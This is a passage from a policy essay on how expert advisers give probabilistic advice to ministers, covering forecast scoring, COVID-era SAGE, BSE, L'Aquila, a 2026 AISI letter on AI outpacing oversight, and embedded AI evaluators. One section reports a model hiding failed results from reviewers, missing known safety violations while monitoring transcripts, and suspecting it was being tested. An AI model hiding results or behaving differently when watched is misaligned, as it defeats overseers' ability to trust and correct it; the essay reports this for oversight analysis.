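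The minister should see the spread of estimates as well as the combined figure. Before the Abbottabad raid, Obama's advisers gave estimates from 30% or 40% up to 95% that bin Laden was there, and Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in another article that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single number. They have a point when the task is to choose between actions, but an average would have hidden why the advisers disagreed, which Obama learned by asking. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, had put the chance at 60%, while the head of the team hunting bin Laden had put it at 95%. Morell explained that the counterterrorism staff trusted their methods after recent successes, whereas he remembered the CIA's mistake about Iraqi weapons.

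### Scoring the estimates

Nobody can tell from a single outcome whether a forecast of 70% was good, but a set of forecasts can be informative. The usual measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all *n* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. Lower is better. Here are four invented forecasts about the three months after a model's release.

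| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider publishes a way past the safeguards | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| A rival releases a model that is as good at hacking | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The developer withdraws the model | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A bank reports a break-in by the model | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The errors add up to 0.50, so the score is 0.125. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would get 0.25. The bank forecast accounts for most of the error, but four forecasts are far too few to judge the forecaster's skill.

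A low score can also be misleading when the event is rare. If two of 40 new models are dangerous, an adviser who gives each one a 5% chance of being dangerous scores 0.0475. Her calibration is perfect, since 5% of the models are dangerous, but her forecasts don't help anyone find the two dangerous ones.

Officials who have never scored their own estimates tend to be badly overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, mostly about current facts such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280 (lower is better), and 68% of them would have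 scored better by answering 50% to every question.

The officials were also too ready to believe what a question suggested. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%. An AI institute could ask half its experts for the chance that a model can do something and the other half for the chance that it can't, then compare the answers.

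These were quick answers to a survey, so the errors may be larger than those in a considered report. Friedman mentions a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the opposite problem, underconfidence. They were writing for real readers in a unit that had used numbers for years, which may explain the difference, although the questions were different too.

#### Training and teams

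A little training helps. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for officials who had not read it (lower is better). Nearly all of the gain came from giving less extreme answers. The training is quick but only a first step, since the officials who received it still did worse than 0.25.

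The Good Judgment Project, a US-funded forecasting tournament that began in 2011, recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast world events. They were only moderately overconfident. Events they called 95% likely happened about 85% of the time. A one-hour online course on avoiding common errors improved the accuracy of forecasters randomly assigned to take it. Forecasters assigned to teams that shared information and argued online did better than those working alone. Teams do not always help, because like-minded people can push one another towards more extreme views. Asking for private estimates before the discussion, as IDEA does, reduces this risk.

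#### Should better forecasters count for more?

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. The experts answer the real questions along with test questions whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Each expert gets one score for calibration, which is high when their ranges contain the truth about as often as they should, and another for keeping the ranges narrow. An expert's weight is the two scores multiplied together, or zero if their calibration is very poor.

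If the experts who said 10%, 30% and 60% had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined estimate would be 21% instead of 33%.

The evidence for weighting is good but not decisive. When Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2017, the weighted estimates beat equally weighted ones in all but one. But that comparison set the weights and judged the results on the same questions, which favours weighting. The advantage shrank when they set the weights on some questions and tested them on others. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, had criticised this reuse of questions in 2008, and doubted that weighting reliably beat a simple average on new ones.

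Weights based on experts' answers to a few test questions are also unreliable. Suppose an overconfident expert's "90%" ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. With ten test questions, he still has a 15% chance of missing no more than one and looking well calibrated. In an emergency, an institute without test questions ready should weight its experts equally. It could write some beforehand from its own unpublished results, for example by asking experts how many of 20 attempts a model completed on a task they haven't seen.

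#### Forecasts about AI

Good forecasters of world events have done poorly on AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, so the Brier scores on the question were about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters.

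When the institute checked the forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. Faster general progress than the forecasters expected could explain all four errors, so they are not independent. AISI made an error in the same direction in 2026, when it expected its hardest hacking range to last much longer than it did. An adviser who expects that no model will be able to do something next year should be reluctant to tell a minister that the chance of one doing it is below 10%.

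### Events that happen only once

Probabilities are harder to defend for events that have never happened, such as an AI agent shutting down a national power grid, because there are no similar past cases to check a forecast of 5% against. A critic could reasonably say that the number describes only the adviser's state of mind, and that printing it makes a guess look like a measurement. The UK government uses words instead of numbers for a similar reason. It says that most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise.

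Stating a probability in words still involves guessing a number. A British analyst who writes "highly unlikely" has chosen a range of about 10% to 20%, and a reader who doesn't see that range will substitute their own. A minister also needs a number to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. If the precaution costs a twentieth of what the disaster would, it breaks even when the chance of disaster is 5%. "Remote chance" covers everything up to about 5%, so a minister who hears only those words can't tell whether the chance is close to break-even.

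*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals that tested whether numbers mislead people. Officials who received numbers rather than words were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But the critics were right that numbers can do harm, because officials who made the estimates themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially those who were least accurate. This is a reason to train the people who produce the numbers.

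Advisers can make the probability of a one-off event easier to estimate by dividing the event into steps. Suppose an attack on a hospital requires criminals to get past a model's safeguards (90% likely), then choose a hospital as a target (50%), and then defeat its defences (20%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 9%. Testers can measure the first in a week, and the hospital's own security staff can help estimate the third. The second is mostly a guess, and the breakdown lets the minister see that the 9% depends on it. The result will be too low if the attackers have another route that the adviser left out.

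If one expert estimates a probability of 0.1% and another 50%, and neither can explain the other's reasoning, advisers should report both figures rather than the average, which mainly reflects whom the institute invited. The same applies to test results that two teams can't reconcile. Advisers should also round their estimates, because readers will put less trust in "about 10%" than in "9.4%" and find it just as useful.

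An institute can check the accuracy of its advisers' probability estimates before a disaster happens by having them forecast test results. Before each round of tests, staff can write down the chance that the model will complete each task, then score their forecasts when the results come in. With 50 tasks per model and ten models a year, each tester would have 500 scored forecasts a year. Predicting test results well wouldn't prove that someone can predict attacks, but a tester whose "90%" predictions come true only 60% of the time should not tell a minister that anything is almost certain.

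## How advice reaches the person who decides

Before a committee's advice reaches a prime minister, somebody has to condense hours of argument into a few minutes of talk or a few pages of text. In 2020 Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, did this for SAGE. In November 2026 the heads of AISI did it themselves, in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the risk that AI will advance beyond human control. Burnham had the letter published the next day, so anyone could compare what the advisers wrote with what he said.

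### What gets lost on the way

A prime minister needs to know that some modellers estimate a doubling time about half as long as the official one, but not which university built which model. Disagreements like this tend to disappear early, because once the committee has agreed on a figure, the adviser's job is to explain it. Conditions disappear too, so "London will run out of beds if people carry on as they are" easily becomes "London will run out of beds".

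Ministers may also fail to understand the advice that reaches them. Vallance wrote private notes most evenings during the pandemic, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later obtained. In them he described Boris Johnson struggling with graphs and the idea of a doubling time. He told the Inquiry that when a science adviser on a European call mentioned a leader who had great trouble with exponential curves, everybody laughed because their own leaders had the same problem.

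An adviser can avoid this problem by doing the arithmetic for the minister. If the adviser reports only that cases double every three to five days, the minister has to work out what that means for hospitals. Whitty's paper of 18 March 2020 estimated when London's intensive care beds would fill, but it gave Johnson only one date, based on a doubling time that was too long. People remember a single date better than a range, so a wrong date does more harm.

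### What an adviser can say in private

An adviser can tell a prime minister in private that he has misread a graph, or pass on a hunch the committee has not yet discussed. Few advisers would do either if the conversation were going to be published. Some facts also have to stay secret for a while, such as an unrepaired weakness in a bank's software.

The drawback of private advice is that nobody else can correct it. Vallance and Whitty differed slightly over restrictions in March 2020. Vallance's notes describe Whitty as "a delayer", while Whitty told the Inquiry that their differences were small and that he had worried about the harm restrictions would do, especially if they came too early. Johnson could have learned from that difference only if both men let him see it. The public knew even less, because the government did not release SAGE's minutes from those weeks until the end of May.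 Until then, people depended largely on what ministers and advisers told them at press conferences.

A workable rule would be that an adviser may be blunter in private but must give the same facts and probabilities as in the written record. If he tells the prime minister 60% in conversation, the minutes should also give 60%, not "possible".

Ministers also have to tell the adviser what they are planning. According to the BBC, Vallance said he did not know about Eat Out to Help Out, which subsidised restaurant meals in August 2020, until the day the government announced it. He thought it "highly likely" that the scheme had fuelled deaths. Rishi Sunak, who created the scheme as chancellor, denied that it caused the second wave and said it saved jobs. He also told the Inquiry that the advisers had several weeks after the announcement to object. That is a fair point, but they would have had more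 influence before the government publicly committed to the scheme.

### "Following the science"

Ministers had been telling the public for months that they were "following the science" when they launched that scheme without asking their chief scientist. The Inquiry criticised the phrase for blurring who was responsible for decisions. Whitty said that he and Vallance were pleased with it at first, because it suggested that the government took science seriously, but soon saw it as a burden.

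Scientists could estimate how many lives an earlier lockdown might save, but science could not determine how many weeks of school those lives were worth, or what Johnson should do. SAGE was also not equipped to estimate all the harms a lockdown might cause. Infectious disease specialists dominated it, and, as the BBC noted, there was no formal way to assess harm to mental health or education. Whitty told the Inquiry that this concerned him. Ministers who followed SAGE were therefore relying on a group that had studied the harm from infection closely and other harms much less.

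The slogan has some merit, because the government needed people to stay at home and the public trusts scientists far more than politicians. But a minister who uses that trust to justify a policy makes the scientists answerable for choices they did not make, and leaves voters unsure whom to blame if the policy fails. It would be more honest for the minister to explain what SAGE advised, what else he considered, and why he decided as he did.

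### Recommendation, options or assessment

Advisers can help keep these roles apart through the form of their advice. Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in a week, and testers find that it can break into weakly defended company networks. The testers could report this in one of three forms.

| Form | What the minister might read | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Ask the developer to wait a month. | The minister can act at once | It hides a choice about what matters most |
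| Options with consequences | A month's delay would give companies time to repair weaknesses but would hold up a useful product. A private warning would protect fewer companies and cost little. | The minister can see what each choice gives up | It takes longer, and the author can slant the list |
| Assessment of risk | There is a 10% chance that criminals will use the model in a serious attack this winter. | Advisers stay within what they know | The minister may not know what to do about it |

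A recommendation suits a deadline of minutes or hours, and it forces the adviser to take a position. American reactor operators have to recommend how to protect the public in a General Emergency, because a governor with half an hour to decide has no time to commission an options paper. But every recommendation involves a value judgement. Take the 10% chance of an attack in the table, and suppose that a month's delay would prevent the attack and cost £20 million. A minister who puts the damage from an attack at £100 million expects to lose £10 million without the delay, which is less than the delay would cost, and should refuse it. A minister who puts the damage at £500 million, perhaps because hospitals could be among the victims, expects to lose £50 million and should ask for the delay. The testers' evidence is the same in both cases, so an adviser who recommends the delay has chosen the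 higher valuation, probably without noticing.

Setting out options leaves the choice to the minister. Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, calls an adviser who works this way an "honest broker". But an official who wants a particular result can still steer the minister by putting it between two absurd alternatives. Somebody also has to work out the consequences of each option, and AI testers may know very little about how a delay would affect a company or Britain's relations with Washington.

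The best argument for giving a minister an assessment without a recommendation is that the advisers are less likely to be suspected of shaping the evidence to fit a policy they like. Intelligence analysts normally describe a threat and leave the response to others, partly for this reason. An assessment can also be ready sooner than a recommendation. Its weakness is that a minister can agree with all of it and still do nothing, or do whatever he had already planned.

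When a government has a few days' notice of a model release, it is usually best to give the minister a set of options with the consequences of each, and to have a recommendation ready if the minister asks for one. When a danger is still some way off, an assessment is a sensible start, as long as someone is already working on the options.

### AISI's letter to Andy Burnham

AISI chose something close to a bare assessment in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated Sunday 29 November. Henry de Zoete is the institute's director and Nate Burnikell its director of research. The letter is four pages long, according to EconoTimes' *GOV.UK Publishes Four-Page AI Security Institute Letter to Burnham* (2026).

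On Monday afternoon Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the House of Commons' other committees. The session began with questions about the previous week's cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Early on, Burnham told the chair that he had "something significant to say about AI" and asked whether to say it then or later (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When Liam Byrne raised AI, Burnham read out two passages from the letter. His office published the full letter that afternoon.

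De Zoete and Burnikell told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. In their main judgement, they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and that the consequences for harm could be significant.

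They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might become available only "once it is already under way", as Self (2026) reported in *Burnham*. If so, a government that waits for proof will act too late.

#### The evidence

Faisal (2026), *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, gives the fullest public account of the evidence, some of which comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

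Both figures show that the companies rely heavily on AI, but neither measures how much faster they are making progress. The figures depend heavily on what Anthropic counts as leading a piece of work and on how OpenAI priced its agents' time. Leaving out shares also makes the agents look more important, because AI researchers get much of their pay in shares.

In AISI's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When it had to check transcripts for safety violations that the testers already knew about, it missed them in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when the testers also showed it the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning). Perhaps the reasoning contained plausible excuses that Astra accepted. These failures matter because companies increasingly need AI to supervise AI, as people can't read everything that thousands of agents do.

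In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being examined, so it may behave differently in ordinary use, and probably no better.

According to AISI's figures, the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete by itself had also been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Tasks get about 2.8 times longer in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and about 5.3 times longer if it doubles every five.

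This evidence supports the main judgement better on capabilities than on oversight. Showing that capabilities are advancing faster than oversight requires measuring both over time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a series of measurements for hacking ability, but its transcript results cover only one model. It could build a second series by giving every new model the same transcripts to check. If the share of missed violations rose from one generation to the next, the judgement would be much stronger. AISI had been working on the question for some time, and in May it published a report on whether overseeing AI would become harder.

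The IFP, a Washington think tank, had come to a similar view of the evidence before the letter. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research. The IFP examined their case and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far this would accelerate AI or what risks it would bring. It still thought some preparation was justified.

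Burnham added that more AI-assisted cyberattacks were reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the numbers, which could have been seven attacks in November and six in the previous six months, or 700 and 600. Reports may also have risen because victims had begun to look harder for signs of AI.

#### What probability, and what confidence?

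The main judgement contains no number and no term from the British government's scale of probability terms. "Could" can mean almost any probability above zero. "Highly uncertain" might describe how likely the danger is or how good the evidence is.

| Possible meaning | Probability | Confidence | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| This could happen, but we can't estimate how likely it is | Not given | Not given | Ask AISI for an estimate |
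| This probably won't happen, but the risk is serious | Perhaps 10–40% | Low | Prepare safeguards and decide what would trigger them |
| This will probably happen, but our evidence is thin | Above 50% | Low | Start restricting the riskiest work now, and pay for better evidence |

"We believe" suggests the last reading, while "could" suggests the first. The American rule against putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence is meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

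The judgement also has no date, and it applies only "on the current course". If governments act and nothing goes wrong, nobody will be able to tell whether it was correct. The same was true of SAGE's worst cases. AISI could have made it easier to use and to check by writing something like this, with invented figures:

*On the current course, it is likely (55–75%) that by the end of 2027 the best monitoring tools will miss most serious violations by the newest models. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because we have tested monitoring on only a few models.*

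De Zoete and Burnikell had a good reason to avoid giving a number, because headlines would have repeated it by the evening without its conditions. Even without a number, at least one headline left out the uncertainty. The headline on Faisal's article described AI as "outpacing human oversight", without the word "could".

#### How the wording hardened

Burnham quoted the advisers' uncertainty accurately, but between the two passages he quoted, he added his own comment that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Within hours, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed those words to AISI's letter.

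His own language also grew firmer. In the official announcement, the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", but in the committee room he told MPs "we're at the tipping point", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A prime minister is entitled to go further than his advisers, because his job is to persuade other governments to act. The letter came out the same day, so readers could distinguish the advice from Burnham's own view, which Johnson's audience in March 2020 could not do.

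#### What the government did with it

None of the passages that Burnham read out, or that reporters quoted, sets out options. The response came from Burnham. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he announced an AI cabinet committee, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails:

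- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluation of their models.

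The prime minister can't have planned all this after reading a letter dated the day before. On the Saturday he had already asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their research and how worried they were, and he intended to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. He told MPs that his statement drew on talks with AISI, the companies and other leaders. The letter most likely recorded what AISI had already told him, in a form he could publish. A published letter is useful because the public can hold both the advisers and the prime minister to it, although advisers who know it will be published may write more cautiously.

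The response mixes quick and slow steps, and none of those announced would directly slow the development that worried AISI. Leaders are due to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will be about five times today's by then. Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times. He also needs cooperation from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

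Two days later, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the public more practical advice when he suggested that people open a second bank account in case of attacks (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). This precaution is modest, but it is cheap and easy to reverse, and people can take it without knowing whether the chance of an attack is 5% or 50%.

### A one-page brief

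An AI institute with an urgent finding could give a minister the assessment and the options on one page. The example below returns to the invented model that broke into a copy of a bank's network in 14 of 20 attempts, three days before its planned release. All the figures are made up.

| Part | What the minister reads |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Should we warn the banks, and should we ask the developer to delay Friday's release? We need an answer by noon on Thursday. |
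| Main judgement | If the release goes ahead unchanged, criminals are likely (60%) to use the model to break into a British bank by 1 March. |
| Confidence | High that the model can attack a weakly defended network. Low on what criminals will do, because we are guessing from earlier models. |
| Evidence | Our first team saw 14 successes in 20 attempts. A second team, on a different network, saw 11 in 20. The previous model managed two. |
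| Weakest assumption | Our practice networks had no security staff watching. Real banks do. |
| Disagreement | Our experts' estimates run from 35% to 80%. They differ mainly on how quickly banks would notice an attack. |
| Options | Do nothing: 60%. Warn the banks privately today: about 45%, at little cost, though the news may leak. Warn them and ask for a week's delay: about 30%, but the developer may refuse. |
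| Not yet checked | Whether the safeguards hold against a specialist. If they survive until Thursday morning, we will lower the 60% to about 40%. |
| Next update | Thursday, 10 a.m., from a named person with a telephone number. |

The decision comes first so that a minister interrupted after two lines still knows what he has to decide and when. The page contains no recommendation, but the adviser should bring one, along with the value judgement behind it, such as how much disruption to customers would justify a week's delay. The page also has no room for the test methods, so the adviser should take the list of assumptions to the meeting and have someone who ran the tests available by telephone. Afterwards the institute should file the page exactly as the minister saw it, with the time and a note of what he decided. On 1 March it can score the forecast for the option he chose.

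## How advisers stay independent of ministers and companies

A minister who reads a one-page brief about a dangerous model can't tell whether anyone softened it. Politicians may have let the testers know they wanted good news. The developer controls most of the evidence and may have withheld some of it. The testers want access to the next model and want to seem right about the last one. Each pressure needs its own remedy, because a law that stops ministers from sacking advisers does nothing about a company that withholds data.

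### Ministers who want reassurance

In February 1989 a group of scientists led by the zoologist Richard Southwood told the British government that BSE, or mad cow disease, was most unlikely to affect people, but that if they were wrong "the implications would be extremely serious". For the next seven years ministers mostly repeated the reassurance without the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new and fatal brain disease in ten people. The brain disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

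A public inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied about BSE. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote, and they were so afraid of an irrational scare that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which Phillips judged a mistake. Southwood's group had put its doubt in writing, and nobody needed to ask the scientists to change their findings. The doubt got little attention because nobody in government had a reason to repeat it.

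By March 2009, small earthquakes had shaken L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months, and a local technician was alarming people with predictions of a big one. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, sent some of the country's leading earthquake experts to a meeting there on 31 March. He had already decided what he wanted from it. In a telephone call the day before, which investigators had tapped, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down.

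The experts said that nobody can predict earthquakes and that a large one was unlikely but possible. Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, a theory that seismologists reject. He also agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some of the victims usually went outside after a tremor but stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance.

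In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. The acquittals seem right, because the worst of the false reassurance came from an official and not from the science. But most of the experts went home and left the talking to officials, when they could have protected the town and themselves with a two-sentence statement that evening.

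This kind of pressure also harms the minister who applies it. In the invented example used earlier, an AI institute tests 40 models a year and flags six, of which two are dangerous. Suppose its staff know that ministers dislike alarms and persuade themselves to drop three of the six flags, including one for a dangerous model. The institute now clears 37 models instead of 34, and one of the 37 is dangerous. The minister's office will probably notice only that the institute raises fewer alarms.

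### SAGE's closed meetings

In the first months of COVID-19, the British government did not publish the names of SAGE's participants, its minutes or most of its papers. Patrick Vallance told MPs in April 2020 that SAGE was following security advice and that secrecy also protected the scientists from lobbying. Both reasons had some merit. Several of the scientists later received threats, and in 2021 two men accosted Chris Whitty in a London park.

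Secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking who attended SAGE's meetings. On 24 April 2020 the Guardian reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended. Downing Street said he had gone to listen and ask questions. That may be all he did, and an adviser who understands the science is useful to a prime minister. But people had heard for weeks that ministers were following the science, and without access to minutes they could not check whether the government had influenced the scientists' advice.

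David King, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, responded by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which held its first meeting live on YouTube on 4 May. The government published the names of most SAGE participants the same day and the minutes at the end of the month, then released minutes and papers regularly. King's group deserves some of the credit, although MPs and journalists had been asking for this too.

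Independent SAGE was a mixed success as a model of independence. It was open, answered questions from the public, and let its members criticise the government freely. But it also campaigned for policies, such as trying to eliminate the virus from Britain, and its name made it easy to mistake for the official body, SAGE. Viewers could not always tell its epidemiology from its politics, and its founders had made the same complaint about the government. Scientists could work with both bodies, as Susan Michie and Stephen Reicher did by also sitting on SAGE's group of behavioural scientists.

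### CAISSI's informal line to the White House

The American AI institute, CAISSI, now faces a similar question. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News), that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. CAISSI had no permanent head. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, his successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute was filling in. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

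The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI or say whom its staff work for. It said that Trump had formally set up his Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry, but the story gives no example of a changed finding. The centre's halt to publication is easier to verify, though it was only partial. Its assessments of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came out in July and September. If the centre publishes its findings on Chinese models but keeps those on American models private, readers will get a lopsided picture even if everything it publishes is accurate. There may be an innocent explanation, such as confidentiality terms in its agreements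 with American developers, but the government has not offered one.

### Companies that control the evidence

Advisers also depend on companies for information. Since October 2026 the two best-known American developers have let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the material to outsiders who can report their conclusions. Much of the evaluators' independence then depends on who decides what goes into the report.

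The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research and Transluce, two of the groups that followed at OpenAI, also study how models misbehave.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
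| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Anything in categories fixed beforehand; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | On request, confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | On request, intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models may appear |
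| What evaluators can tell readers | Whether redactions affected their findings | How redactions affected their conclusions | Whether restrictions affected their conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Anthropic's terms look more generous than OpenAI's, mainly because METR's team can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic also says it can't veto METR's findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that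 none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the worst restriction for a government, because those are the models it would most want early warning about. Transluce's full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the management will see those results, but no government is listed as a recipient.

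Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it may also keep an engineer's warning from reaching the public. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the evaluator scheme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but should also say clearly that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

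#### What redaction did to one report

A company can remove much of the evidence from an assessment without changing the conclusions, as METR's work at Anthropic between August and October 2026 shows. METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main judgements about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a broader power than it described in its October announcement.

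According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

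McCandlish's argument has merit because, if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a recipe for it would add to the danger that METR was measuring. But Anthropic also gains commercially from keeping the recipe secret, so it shouldn't be the only judge of what to hide. METR has sometimes checked such decisions. It read the unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by the company's models and said publicly whether it agreed with the reasons for each kind of cut (METR, 2026). A government institute with security clearances could do the same for METR's own report.

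Private access also let METR compare what Anthropic had written for different readers. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was true, but a minister who read it might have assumed a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

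Evaluators used to have much weaker rights. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. As recently as October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

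### Advisers who want to be invited back

An evaluator that needs a company's cooperation may censor itself. METR was unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report explains how METR's need for good relations with the companies affected the work. Any company could withdraw without the public being told. METR contested few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings.

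Cutting a weak and irrelevant claim is ordinary good editing. The companies' right to withdraw silently is a more serious concern, because readers would never have known if a fifth company had joined and then left over a bad result.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. He also argues that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has, which is hard to dispute. In METR's defence on the question of ties, it takes no money from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free computing from them, and it has published findings unfavourable to Anthropic. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated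 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

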